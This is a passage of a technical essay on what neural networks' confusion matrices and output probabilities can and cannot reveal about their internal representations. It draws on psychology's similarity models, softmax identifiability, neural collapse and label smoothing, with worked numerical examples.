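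This changes the map. For three items at 0, 1 and 2, we can divide the noisy similarities by 0.523, so that each item has similarity 1 to itself, and convert them to distances with Shepard's logarithm. Neighbours are then 0.26 apart and the two end items 0.94 apart. No three points can have these distances, because 0.26 + 0.26 is less than 0.94. If we assume Gaussian decay instead, the distances are 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97, which puts the items almost on a straight line and evenly spaced, as they should be. Gaussian decay therefore gives a better map of the averages, even though it is the wrong curve for a single trial.

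Noise can also hide the type of distance. Ennis and colleagues computed average similarities for 16 imaginary stimuli, using exponential decay and city-block distance on every trial. When they fitted a Gaussian curve to the averages, straight-line distance explained 98% of the variance and city-block distance 95%, so an experimenter would have wrongly chosen straight-line distance. The gap is small and comes from a single set of noise values, but it shows that Nosofsky's data and Shepard's theory could both be right. In *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, Nosofsky (1988) found the proposal highly promising but noted that nobody had yet tested how accurately it fitted real data.

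Non-metric scaling avoids part of the problem, since equal noise on every item in this example doesn't change the order of the similarities. Unequal noise can change the order, so Ennis and colleagues estimated each item's position and noise together. They tried the method on 36 artificial stimuli.

In networks, the curve may also go flat at large distances. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose similarity falls with distance only up to a limit ε and stays at a fixed low level beyond it. Limited numerical precision could cause this, and so could units that output zero for every negative sum. If such a model has to decide which of two items is closer to a third, and both lie beyond the limit, their similarities to the third are equal. The model then chooses each with probability ½, however far away they are, so these errors contain no information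 about distance. A small network trained for the paper developed such a limit by itself, and its performance closely followed the predictions for similarity that falls in a straight line. Neither the exponential nor the Gaussian is therefore a safe default for a network. Where activations are available, researchers can plot confusions against measured distances before they choose a curve.

### Deterministic networks and noisy observers

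A person who hears the same recording of g twice may write "g" the first time and "d" the second, because noise spreads one stimulus over many internal states. A network run without sampling computes the same logits each time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so it repeats any misclassification, and running the same image again adds no information. The spread within a class comes instead from the variety of inputs. The small classifier of the first section classified 16 of 100 cats as dogs because those 16 images differed from the other 84.

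The confusions depend on how the researcher chose the images. A test set with more badly lit cats may raise the estimated similarity of cats and dogs, even though the network hasn't changed. The shape of the decay also depends on the test set, because the scatter of the images acts like Ennis's noise.

Researchers can add variation on purpose, for example by adding a different pattern of random pixels to each copy of an image. This changes the activations, so it is fairly similar to noise in the senses. When a network produces a single answer, sampling that answer from the softmax probabilities doesn't change the activations, because the sampling happens after the last layer.

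### Averages that describe nobody

In 1994 Gregory Ashby, Todd Maddox and William Lee warned that averaging over people changes the structure of confusion data. Suppose that one listener hears voicing correctly nine times out of ten but guesses at the place of articulation, while another hears place and guesses at voicing. When a talker says p, they answer as follows, in percent:

| | "p" | "t" | "b" | "d" |
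|---|---|---|---|---|
| First listener | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Second listener | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 45 | 25 | 25 | 5 |

The first listener's map has two points, one for p and t and one for b and d. The second listener's map also has two points, one for p and b and one for t and d. Non-metric scaling of the two listeners' averaged errors would produce a square, with voicing along one side and place along the other. A researcher would conclude that people hear both features, when the first listener hears only voicing and the second only place.

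Ashby, Maddox and Lee found that multidimensional scaling and the similarity choice model often fit averaged data very well even when they fail for every individual. They suspected that averaging evens out individual asymmetries, which makes any table look more like those the models can produce. A good fit to averaged data is therefore not evidence that the model describes any individual. This objection applies to the Morse data, which must be pooled across participants because each one judged only about a quarter of the pairs.

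The simplest remedy is to draw a separate map for each person. Another is a method that Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published in 1970, which gives everyone the same dimensions but different weights:

d_ij² = Σ_r w_r (x_ir − x_jr)²

Here x_ir is the position of item i on dimension r, and w_r is the weight that one person gives to that dimension. The first listener would have a large weight for voicing and none for place. The weights also fix the axes, since rotating the map would usually worsen the fit.

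For networks, the closest equivalent to an individual person is a training run. Green, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence*, trained each of their networks 30 times from different random starting weights and averaged the results, so that the quirks of one run would not matter. Averaging is sensible for measuring typical performance but riskier for making a map, because two runs might rely on different features, as the two listeners do. Averaging over prompts carries the same risk for a language model.

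Pooling over images is harder to avoid, because a deterministic network gives only one answer per image. But a researcher can group the images, for instance by lighting or background, and check whether each group gives the same map.

### Perception and decision

People may confuse two sounds because the sounds seem alike, or because they put the boundary between the two answers in an odd place. General recognition theory, which Ashby and James Townsend published in 1986, represents both causes. Each item produces a cloud of points, usually with a normal distribution, and boundaries divide the space into one region per answer. A confusion occurs when a point lands in the wrong region.

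A listener tries to identify four consonants that combine two levels of voicing with two places of articulation. Perception is separable if the distribution of perceived voicing is the same for both places, and the distribution of perceived place is the same for both levels of voicing. Decision is separable if the listener uses the same cut-off for voicing whatever the perceived place, and the same cut-off for place whatever the perceived voicing. Researchers hoped to tell from the listener's confusions which kind of separability had failed.

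Noah Silbert and Robin Thomas proved in 2013 that this is not generally possible in the standard version of the theory, which has four items, normally distributed clouds and straight boundaries. For example, let x be perceived voicing and y perceived place. The clouds are centred at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each direction. Suppose the listener divides voicing at x = 0 but divides place along the sloping line y = x/2. Perception is then separable, but decision is not.

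We can describe the same points with a new coordinate, y′ = y − x/2. The sloping boundary becomes y′ = 0, so the decision is separable. But the two clouds that were both centred at y = 1 are now centred at y′ = 0.5 and y′ = 1.5, depending on voicing, and the noise in x and y′ is correlated, so perception is no longer separable. No point has crossed a boundary, so all 16 entries of the confusion matrix are unchanged. Rescaling a unit in the small classifier was the same kind of change.

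In 2015 Fabian Soto and colleagues proposed solving this by analysing several people together, on the assumption that all of them share the same clouds, apart from some stretching. Silbert and Thomas replied in 2017 that this works only if the assumption is true. A model in which people's clouds differ more freely, but everyone decides separably, fits equally well. They recommended that researchers fix the angle between the dimensions by convention.

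In a network, researchers can observe the clouds directly by recording the activations for each class at some layer. If it is the last layer before the logits, they can also compute the boundaries from the weights. These measurements locate the points and boundaries in that layer's coordinates, but they don't establish where perception ends and decision begins, because everything after any given layer could count as the decision. Researchers can partly test this by freezing the network up to that layer and training a new output layer on the same classes. Confusions that disappear came from the later layers. Those that remain suggest that the classes overlap in the frozen activations, or at least that the new output layer cannot separate them.

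### A different map for a different task

A map that describes one task correctly may fail on another. Green and colleagues studied this with tilted patches of blurred stripes. They measured sensitivity as d′, the distance between the average internal evidence for the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that evidence. Researchers can estimate d′ from how often people answer "clockwise" correctly and incorrectly.

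In the first experiment, 12 people judged clear, high-contrast patches tilted by 0.4 to 2.4 degrees from a diagonal line. Sensitivity rose by a constant 0.78 per degree. In the second, 11 people judged faint patches in heavy noise, tilted by 7 to 42 degrees from vertical. Sensitivity stopped rising at about 14 degrees, although accuracy was only 69% to 79% and had room to improve. A map from the first experiment would space the tilts evenly, while one from the second would put every tilt beyond 14 degrees at nearly the same point on its side of vertical.

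Green and colleagues conclude that the relation between tilt and internal evidence varies drastically across tasks, but their network results suggest a simpler explanation. They trained the networks on one task, with tilts of up to 60 degrees, and tested them over the tilt ranges from both experiments with people, using the same contrasts and noise levels throughout. Sensitivity rose linearly up to 2.8 degrees, peaked near 7 and was roughly level from 14 to 49, so a single curve that rises and then flattens produced both patterns. The two experiments with people may have sampled different parts of such a curve. They also differed in contrast, noise and reference angle, so they can't isolate the effect of the task.

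A higher d′ can come from a greater distance between the averages of the evidence or from less noise in it, and a person's answers do not show which. Recordings from inside the networks showed that tilt changed the distance between the averages and had no detectable effect on the noise.

Ivan Tomić and Paul Bays offer clearer evidence that a map built from one task may not apply to another. Their 2024 paper *Perceptual similarity judgments do not predict the distribution of errors in working memory* tests the idea that the more similar two colours look, for example, the more often people misremember one as the other. They measured similarity judgments and memory errors in the same participants for four kinds of visual feature, and found no consistent relation between the shapes of the similarity and error curves.

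One explanation is that similarity depends on which features a person is using. *Features of Similarity* treats the list of features as one people compile for the task at hand. *Respects for Similarity* quotes a 1985 argument by Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin that the weights of features vary with context and task, so two things have no single degree of similarity. The variation may still be orderly. In his 1986 study, Nosofsky drew a map from how often people confused stimuli when identifying them, and used it to predict how people would sort the same stimuli into categories under four different rules. He allowed attention to stretch the map along the dimensions that mattered for each rule and shrink it along the others. He later added that attention might work by reducing the noise along a dimension, which would affect confusions similarly.

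A language model's task changes with the prompt. The model may confuse different animals when asked which are related than when asked which are dangerous, and the activations for the animals' names can also differ if the question comes before them. Researchers should therefore check that a map built from one prompt predicts the errors under another before treating it as a map of the model.

### Too few errors

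The more accurate the network, the more trials this method needs. With 16 classes and 95% accuracy, the 5% of answers that are errors spread over 15 wrong answers per class, so an average wrong cell has a probability of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. To expect 100 answers in such a cell, a researcher needs 100/0.0033, or about 30,000, trials per class and 480,000 in all. Miller and Nicely needed only 4,000 answers per condition because their noise and filters made errors common.

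A hundred answers in each wrong cell is a reasonable target. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 10%. The square-root formula combines two counts, one for each direction, so the similarity is uncertain by about 7%, or 0.07 in a distance of 5.7. With 1,000 trials per class, the average wrong cell would hold only 3.3 answers, and the distance would be uncertain by about 0.4. Even if all wrong answers were equally likely, about one wrong cell in 28 would be empty by chance, giving an infinite distance. Real errors are less evenly spread, so many more cells would be empty.

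The problem grows quickly with the number of classes. The standard validation set of ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. A classifier that gets 80% of the images right makes 10,000 errors, but the confusion matrix has 999,000 cells for errors.

Johannesson reports that when Nosofsky analysed the Morse table in 1991, he replaced its one zero with a 1. That is harmless for a single cell, but if most cells are empty, the researcher's choice of number determines most of the map. Merging classes into larger groups fills the cells but loses detail. Making the images harder to recognise, as psychologists did with speech, produces more errors, but those errors may reflect how the network responds to blur or noise instead of how it arranges clear images. The error patterns that Miller and Nicely found in speech similarly depended on the filter they used.

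Softmax probabilities, where available, usually solve the shortage because every image provides a number for all 15 wrong answers. But they measure something slightly different from the error counts. The average probability of "dog" for cat images can rise because a few cats look very much like dogs, which produces errors, or because many cats look a little like dogs, which may not produce any.

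## What do a network's outputs fix about its internal state?

A network's last layer uses a known formula to compute the probabilities of its answers from the last hidden state. We can therefore work out what these probabilities determine about that state and what they don't.

### Softmax as a choice model

Let h be the last hidden state, the list of activations from which the network computes its logits. Each answer j has a list of output weights w_j, as long as h, and a constant b_j. Its logit is w_j·h + b_j, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Since w_j has as many entries as h, we can plot it as a point in the same space. The dot product then depends on the distance between the two points:

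w_j·h = −½|h − w_j|² + ½|h|² + ½|w_j|²

In the softmax function, the term ½|h|² multiplies every answer's score by the same factor, so it cancels. This leaves:

p(j|h) = β_j exp(−½|h − w_j|²) / Σ_k β_k exp(−½|h − w_k|²),  with β_j = exp(b_j + ½|w_j|²)

This is the similarity choice model that psychologists fitted to confusion data, with a bias β_j and similarity that decays as a Gaussian function of distance. The match is exact for any network that computes its logits this way, however it was trained.

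In the small classifier of the first section, "cat" has the weights (0.5, 0.5) and the constant −0.5. Let "chicken" have (−1, 0.5) and 2.2, and "dog" (0.8, −0.6) and 0.7, which give the logits used there. For the chicken image at (1, 2), the model works out as follows:

| Answer | Squared distance | Similarity | Bias | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 2.50 | 0.287 | 0.78 | 0.223 | 0.21 |
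| "chicken" | 6.25 | 0.044 | 16.9 | 0.741 | 0.69 |
| "dog" | 6.80 | 0.033 | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.10 |

The image lies closest to the cat point, but the classifier answers "chicken" because that answer has a much larger bias. The split between similarity and bias is partly arbitrary. If we add the same list c to every answer's weights, every logit changes by the same amount, c·h, so the probabilities stay the same even though the points move and the biases change with them.

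There is a second difference from the psychologists' model, which compares two items. The softmax formula compares a state with an answer's weights. Suppose that every image of class i produces the same state h_i. If we put the softmax probabilities into the square-root formula for similarity and take the logarithm, we get:

d_ij = ½ (h_i − h_j)·(w_i − w_j)

The distance on the map therefore mixes the difference between the states with the difference between the output weights. For the typical cat at (4, 3), dog at (4, 1) and chicken at (1, 2), the two kinds of distance are:

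| Pair | Between states | From confusions |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Cat and chicken | 3.16 | 2.25 |
| Dog and chicken | 3.16 | 3.25 |

The cat and the dog are equally far from the chicken in the network, but the map puts the dog much further away. This mismatch disappears if each class's weights are proportional to its state. The formula then gives a multiple of the squared distance between states, and we can get the distance itself if we assume Gaussian decay.

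The test for quasi-symmetry can signal that weights and states are not proportional. If they were, the test's two products would be equal, but in this example they differ by 22%. Equal products would not prove that weights and states are proportional, because stretching one axis of the states also leaves the products equal.

### The same outputs from different distances

As the first section described, we can transform hidden activations and undo the change in the outgoing weights. We can do the same with the last hidden state. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace each state h with Ah and each weight vector w with A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A. The dot products, and so the logits, stay the same.

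For example, let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds a state's second coordinate to its first. The state (1, 0) stays where it is, while (0, 1) moves to (1, 1). An answer's weights change from (2, 1) to (2, −1), and its logit for the second state stays at 1, since 0 + 1 = 2 − 1. But the distance between the two states falls from 1.41 to 1, so even complete logits don't determine the distances between states. Their cosine, a common measure of similarity, rises from 0 to 0.71, so by that measure the states are unrelated in one network and fairly similar in the other.

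The same change is possible in much larger networks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as long as they have no normalization layers. The change multiplies every layer's output by the matrix and applies the inverse in the weights that take that output as input.

Most language models have a normalization layer just before the output weights, which restricts this freedom by scaling each state to a fixed length. If that length is 1, the state (1, 1) is impossible, because its length is 1.41. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so Carlini and colleagues' proof still allows them, but they also preserve every distance and angle.

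*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that normalization puts the states on a sphere, which the output weights stretch and rotate into an ellipsoid in the logits. Fitting an ellipsoid to many lists of logits reveals the stretch, and undoing the stretch recovers the sphere. Complete logits can therefore fix the distances between normalized states if the researcher knows that the model normalizes them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) adds that the states must vary enough to determine the ellipsoid.

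These distances reflect only the states' directions, because normalization discards their original lengths. The method is also impractical for large models. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid accurately for a model with 64 dimensions, but the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with 4,096 dimensions would take about 69 billion times as long. Researchers who have the weights don't need to fit an ellipsoid, since they can read the states directly.

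### What averaging hides

So far we have assumed separate probabilities for each input, but a confusion matrix averages over all the images of a class. Suppose a network chooses between A and B, and gives B a probability of 0.5 for every image of A. Another network gives B a probability of 0.1 for half the images of A and 0.9 for the other half. In both confusion matrices, the cell for images of A classified as B is 0.5.

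The two cells come from very different internal states. In the first network, the log-odds (the logit of B minus the logit of A) is zero for every image, so all the states lie on the boundary between the answers. In the second, it is −2.2 for half the images and +2.2 for the others, so the states form two separate groups with none near the boundary. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities doesn't reveal this difference, because the average is zero in both networks. Only the spread distinguishes them, so researchers should keep the probabilities for individual images.

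The probabilities for a single image also determine only part of the network's internal state. With K possible answers, there are K − 1 independent log-odds, and each fixes the state's position along one direction. In a network with ten answers and 512 hidden units, the probabilities depend on at most nine directions, so the state can move along at least 503 others without changing them.

A network's answers without their probabilities fix even less about its internal state. Multiplying every output weight and constant by ten moves the probabilities towards 0 or 1 but never changes the most probable answer. Two geometries can therefore give the same answers but different logits.

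### Counting dimensions

The number of dimensions is easier to recover than distances, because no invertible matrix changes it. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens produces 32,000 logits at each step, but it may compute them from only 4,096 activations. All its logit lists lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. If we collect the lists for more than 4,096 prompts in a table, each further list will be a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the rank of the table. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so researchers compute singular values, which measure how far the lists spread in each direction, and look for a sudden drop in them.

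Carlini and colleagues used this method to estimate the widths of six models whose widths were known. Five estimates were within one of the true width. The estimate for the smallest model, GPT-2 Small, was 757, though its width is 768. They found that the model's states occupy only 757 dimensions, so the rank measures the number of dimensions a model uses rather than its full width.

The rank can exceed the number of features, just as a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve, needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it. Khilar built a small network whose inputs varied in eight dimensions and passed them through a layer that bends the space. The logits had a rank of 40, while measurements within small neighbourhoods of the recovered states gave 7 to 8 dimensions. The weights of the bending layer were even harder to recover. In its first weight matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom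 could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used the corresponding directions.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) examines logits beyond the next token, using a table with one row for each opening text and one column for each combination of a continuation and the token after it. Each entry is that token's logit, adjusted so that the logits at each step average zero. The width of the last layer does not force this table to have a low rank, but a low-rank table approximated it well in a wide range of models. This low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), reports much more structure in logits than in raw probabilities.

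The relations between rows held even when Golowich and colleagues replaced the continuations with random tokens. Each opening text therefore has a fairly stable position in a low-dimensional space, and that position depends only on how the model would continue the text. But the coordinates are again determined only up to an invertible matrix, and they need not match the model's own states. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model has exactly low rank only if a much simpler kind of network can produce the same probabilities. That network keeps a short list of numbers and updates it with a linear rule chosen by each new token. Outputs of this kind could therefore come from a transformer or from something that works quite differently.

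### When outputs fix a state up to a linear map

A quantity is identifiable if the data fix it uniquely, at least up to a stated set of harmless changes. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that last hidden states are identifiable up to an invertible matrix under certain conditions. Suppose that two networks give the same probabilities for every input, and that their states h and h′ both have M entries. The proof has three steps:

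1. For any two answers, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both networks. Taking logarithms gives (w_A − w_B)·h = (w′_A − w′_B)·h′, if we treat the constants b as extra weights.
2. Collect M such equations, choosing the pairs of answers so that the weight differences point in M independent directions. Written as matrices, they become Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′.
3. Since L is invertible, h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′. The same matrix connects the two states for every input.

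The second step needs at least M + 1 answers. Language models usually have tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so they meet this condition easily. Image classifiers often have too few classes.

The small classifier's three answers give two logit differences, which are just enough to recover its two-dimensional state exactly if we know the weights. For the chicken image, the cat logit is 1.2 below the chicken logit, so 1.5h₁ − 2.7 = −1.2 and h₁ = 1. The dog logit is 1.9 below the chicken logit, so 1.8h₁ − 1.1h₂ − 1.5 = −1.9 and h₂ = 2. Without the weights, we would know the states only up to an unknown matrix.

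An invertible matrix keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. If "king" minus "queen" equals "boy" minus "girl" in one network, the same holds in the other. A linear probe can read the same properties from either set of states. But the matrix can change a state's nearest neighbours, which a map of confusions is supposed to show.

### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly equal outputs don't imply nearly equivalent internal states when closeness is measured in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two networks' probabilities, weighting each answer by its probability in the first network.

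KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so unlikely answers barely affect it. Suppose two classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 0.998 for a photograph. The first gives "dog" 0.0019 and "truck" 0.0001, and the second swaps those two numbers. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.005, even though the first rates "dog" 19 times as likely as "truck" and the second reverses that ratio.

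Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a proof. They started with a network in which each input's state points most nearly towards the weights of the right answer. They then made a second network by rearranging the directions that belong to the answers and moving the states accordingly. Both networks prefer the same answer for every input, but no linear map connects their states. As the output weights grow longer, the probabilities of wrong answers shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence. The states stay as they were. A simulation gave these figures, where a correlation of 1 would mean that a linear map connects the two sets of states:

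| Length of output weights | KL divergence | Correlation between states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Another measure of how close two networks' outputs are does guarantee similar internal states. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, rescales them, and takes the largest variation in the difference between the two networks. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the states is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means the states are equivalent. The guarantee is weak, since even with two dimensions it is useful only if ε is below 0.25.

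Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were about 1.55 apart. They had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships and the other between automobiles and horses. Equally good networks can therefore arrange the same classes differently. However, the two networks' outputs were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was above 1.1. Their last hidden state also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to place each of the ten classes near every class it resembles. Trucks and automobiles were still consistently neighbours, so the strongest similarities may survive retraining. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar internal states.

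Much of the evidence that errors give about geometry lies in very small probabilities. A researcher who sees only the top answer, or probabilities rounded to two decimals, loses most of it.

### Equal outputs, different insides

Braun and colleagues extended their work on linear networks to a network with 1,024 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. The ten possible answers constrain at most nine of the hidden layer's 1,024 dimensions, so the activations can vary in the others without affecting the predictions.

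That change preserved the answers, though not necessarily the probabilities. Other changes preserve both exactly. Adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero changes the distances between activations but not the output. Duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also leaves the output unchanged. Representational similarity analysis can therefore give a low score to two networks that compute the same function. In the linear networks, the score fluctuated unpredictably as the weights moved through different solutions to the same task.

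A network can have such an arbitrary geometry even if it performs well on new data and is robust to noise in its input. Adding noise to the weights exposes some of these geometries. When Braun and colleagues did this to the digit networks, those with rescaled or extra units lost accuracy faster than the originals. A damaged network's errors can thus contain evidence that the intact network's errors lack.

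In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, for example, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, which has the same architecture, to reproduce the first's output.

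The activation of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the hidden layers show disorderly patches, and symmetry appears only in the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the mouth opened or one eye winked in the Picbreeder image, while the copy's skull broke up into meaningless distortions. The copy might have held the same features in rotated form, so they also changed the weights in random directions and found the same difference between the two networks.

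No study of these two networks' ordinary outputs could have found the difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. It is less clear how common they are in large models. Kumar and colleagues' evidence includes tests of GPT-3, an old language model, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the same sum wrong in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that the model used different mechanisms for the two sums. But a single mechanism that works less reliably with some words could produce the same errors, and we can't tell which explanation is right from three trials of each sum.

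### How training erases the signal

Training can also remove similarities that a map is meant to show. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers on seven data sets and kept training them after they stopped making errors on their training images. The last hidden states for each class converged towards a single point. The points for different classes moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, and the output weights lined up with these points. They called this neural collapse.

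With C classes, the cosine between any two class means, measured from their centre, approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes. A fully collapsed network would represent cats as no more similar to dogs than to trucks, and would give all wrong answers the same probability. An accurate map of the ten classes would place them at equal distances from each other, which requires nine dimensions. A flat map would show some classes as closer together than others when they are not.

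*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that collapse is the best solution for the standard training objective when all classes are equally common, but that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. In most networks that *The Sign Code* (2026) measured, the states varied more within classes than between them. Researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to new images. If it doesn't, errors on test images may still reflect similarity.

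Collapsed states can also contain information that the outputs don't show. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, so that cats and ships, for example, shared a label, and trained a network on the five labels. The states collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues grouped the states without using the original labels, then trained a probe on the groups. The probe distinguished the ten classes in test images with 93% accuracy.

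Language models are less likely to collapse completely. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the usual conditions for collapse, including training until the errors vanish and having only one correct label for each input. Text doesn't meet the second condition because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The vectors for tens of thousands of tokens also can't all be at equal angles to each other in a few thousand dimensions.

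Label smoothing has a more direct effect on wrong answers. Normally, the training target is a probability of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a small share α of that probability and divides it equally among all the answers, including the right one. With α = 0.1 and ten answers, the target is 0.91 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. A network that matches this target places every wrong logit 4.5 below the right one, whether or not the wrong answer is similar to the right one. *MaxSup* (2025) shows that smoothing adds a penalty equal to α times the gap between the right logit and the average logit.

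In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that smoothing gathers the last hidden states into tight, equally spaced clusters. It also made the networks worse teachers in distillation, a method that trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. They attributed this to a loss of information about how examples resemble other classes. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the conclusion about teaching, arguing that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart and so makes them easier to distinguish. That may help a second network, but it distorts a map of similarities, which should show those classes as close.

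Researchers who map a network's internal representations from its output probabilities need to know how the network was trained. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) proposes training targets that give wrong answers unequal probabilities, so that "truck" can receive more than "frog" for a picture of a car. In a network trained this way, a high probability for "truck" may come from the target as well as from the resemblance between images of cars and trucks.

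## What do the confusions of image classifiers show?

In 2017 three computer scientists studied an image classifier's mistakes the way a psychologist might study slips of the tongue. The classifier was an 18-layer convolutional network, a type that passes small filters over an image, and they had trained it to name the family of the animal in a photograph. The training labels named only families, but the network's confusions followed larger taxonomic groups, up to the order. Dogs, cats and bears, for example, are three families in the order of carnivores. The researchers concluded that the network had learned more structure than its training required.

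### Taxonomy or appearance?

That conclusion depends on how similar the photographs already are. Related animals tend to have similar bodies and often live in similar places, so their pictures share backgrounds too. A program that compared photographs pixel by pixel, without learning anything, might group many of the families the same way. A 152-layer version of the network gave no clearly different result, but we would expect that under both explanations.

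To separate them, researchers can compare three tables of similarity between families: one from the confusions (c), one from the taxonomy (t) and one from the raw pixels (p). The partial correlation measures how well confusions match the taxonomy once pixel similarity is held constant:

r_ct·p = (r_ct − r_cp r_pt) / √( (1 − r_cp²)(1 − r_pt²) )

Suppose that confusions correlate at 0.6 with the taxonomy and at 0.7 with pixel similarity, and that the taxonomy and pixel similarity correlate at 0.8. The partial correlation between confusions and the taxonomy, controlling for pixel similarity, is then only 0.09, so the taxonomy would explain almost nothing that pixel similarity did not. An untrained network of the same design would be a second control, because its activations depend on the images but not on any labels. Even a match that remained after both controls would not show that the network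 stores ancestry, since learned features such as muzzle shape could produce it.

### How confusions change during training

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed mathematically why broad groups should appear in a network's errors. Their *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses two-layer linear networks, which learn a set of patterns, each linking a combination of input features to a combination of outputs. If a is how strongly the network has learned a pattern, training changes it at the rate

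da/dt = 2a(s − a d)

Here s is the strength of the pattern in the correlations between inputs and outputs, and d is its strength in the inputs alone. A pattern that the network has only weakly learned grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so the network learns patterns with larger s first.

Suppose cats and dogs share one feature (fur), cars and trucks share another (wheels), and each of the four classes also has a feature of its own. Each class has a separate label. The patterns for whole groups have s = 1.73 and d = 3, while the patterns that separate cat from dog or car from truck have s = 1 and d = 1. If every pattern starts at 0.001, the network is halfway through learning the group patterns at time 1.8 and the others at time 3.5. At time 2.8, it gives a cat image a score of 0.59 for "cat", 0.38 for "dog" and 0 for both vehicles.

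The grouping of cats with dogs comes entirely from features that the images share, not from these labels, so a network trained on animal families should confuse related families to the extent that they look alike. At the end of training, the scores are 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, and the output no longer shows the grouping, much as happens in neural collapse.

In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) followed six larger networks as they learned to classify photographs. Throughout training, they compared how similar each pair of classes was in its output weights, how often the network confused the two, and how close their names were in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. In one convolutional network, the output weights already separated animals from artefacts after five epochs (passes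 through the training data), but the confusions were still scattered, with a few classes receiving many of the wrong answers. Across the networks, the confusions matched the output weights most closely at around epoch 25, although accuracy kept improving considerably until somewhere between epochs 50 and 100.

Filus and Żarski also ranked each wrong answer by its closeness in meaning to the right one, on a scale where 1 is the closest class, 0 is the most distant, and random errors would average about 0.5. The score rose early in training, peaked, and then fell slightly to about 0.75. Examples from one network suggest a reason for the fall. At epoch 50 it mostly confused related things, but by epoch 299 the remaining errors included a dog hidden in a box, an ant much smaller than the objects around it, and a wok whose label was doubtful. The few errors a network makes at the end of training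 may therefore be a worse guide to its internal representations than the many it makes halfway through.

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, also traced confusions through the layers. Their method, GRAPHIC, trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations at an intermediate layer and records which classes the probe confuses, so it is partly an activation method. The probe's errors show which classes are hard to separate with straight boundaries at that layer, whether or not the network itself confuses them. GRAPHIC can train the probe on the true labels or on the network's own answers, which follow the network's behaviour more closely. It then draws the confusions as arrows between classes and searches for groups of classes with more confusions among them than chance would produce.

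Fröhlich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image set. After one epoch, its accuracy was 3%, and its most frequent answers were "keyboard", "sea" and "possum". When they kept the starting weights but changed the order of the training images, other classes became the most frequent answers. In the choice model, these early tendencies are response biases and contain no information about similarity. By epoch 26, at 55% accuracy, people, trees and animals had formed groups. By epoch 71, at 70%, there were more groups, with fewer confusions between them.

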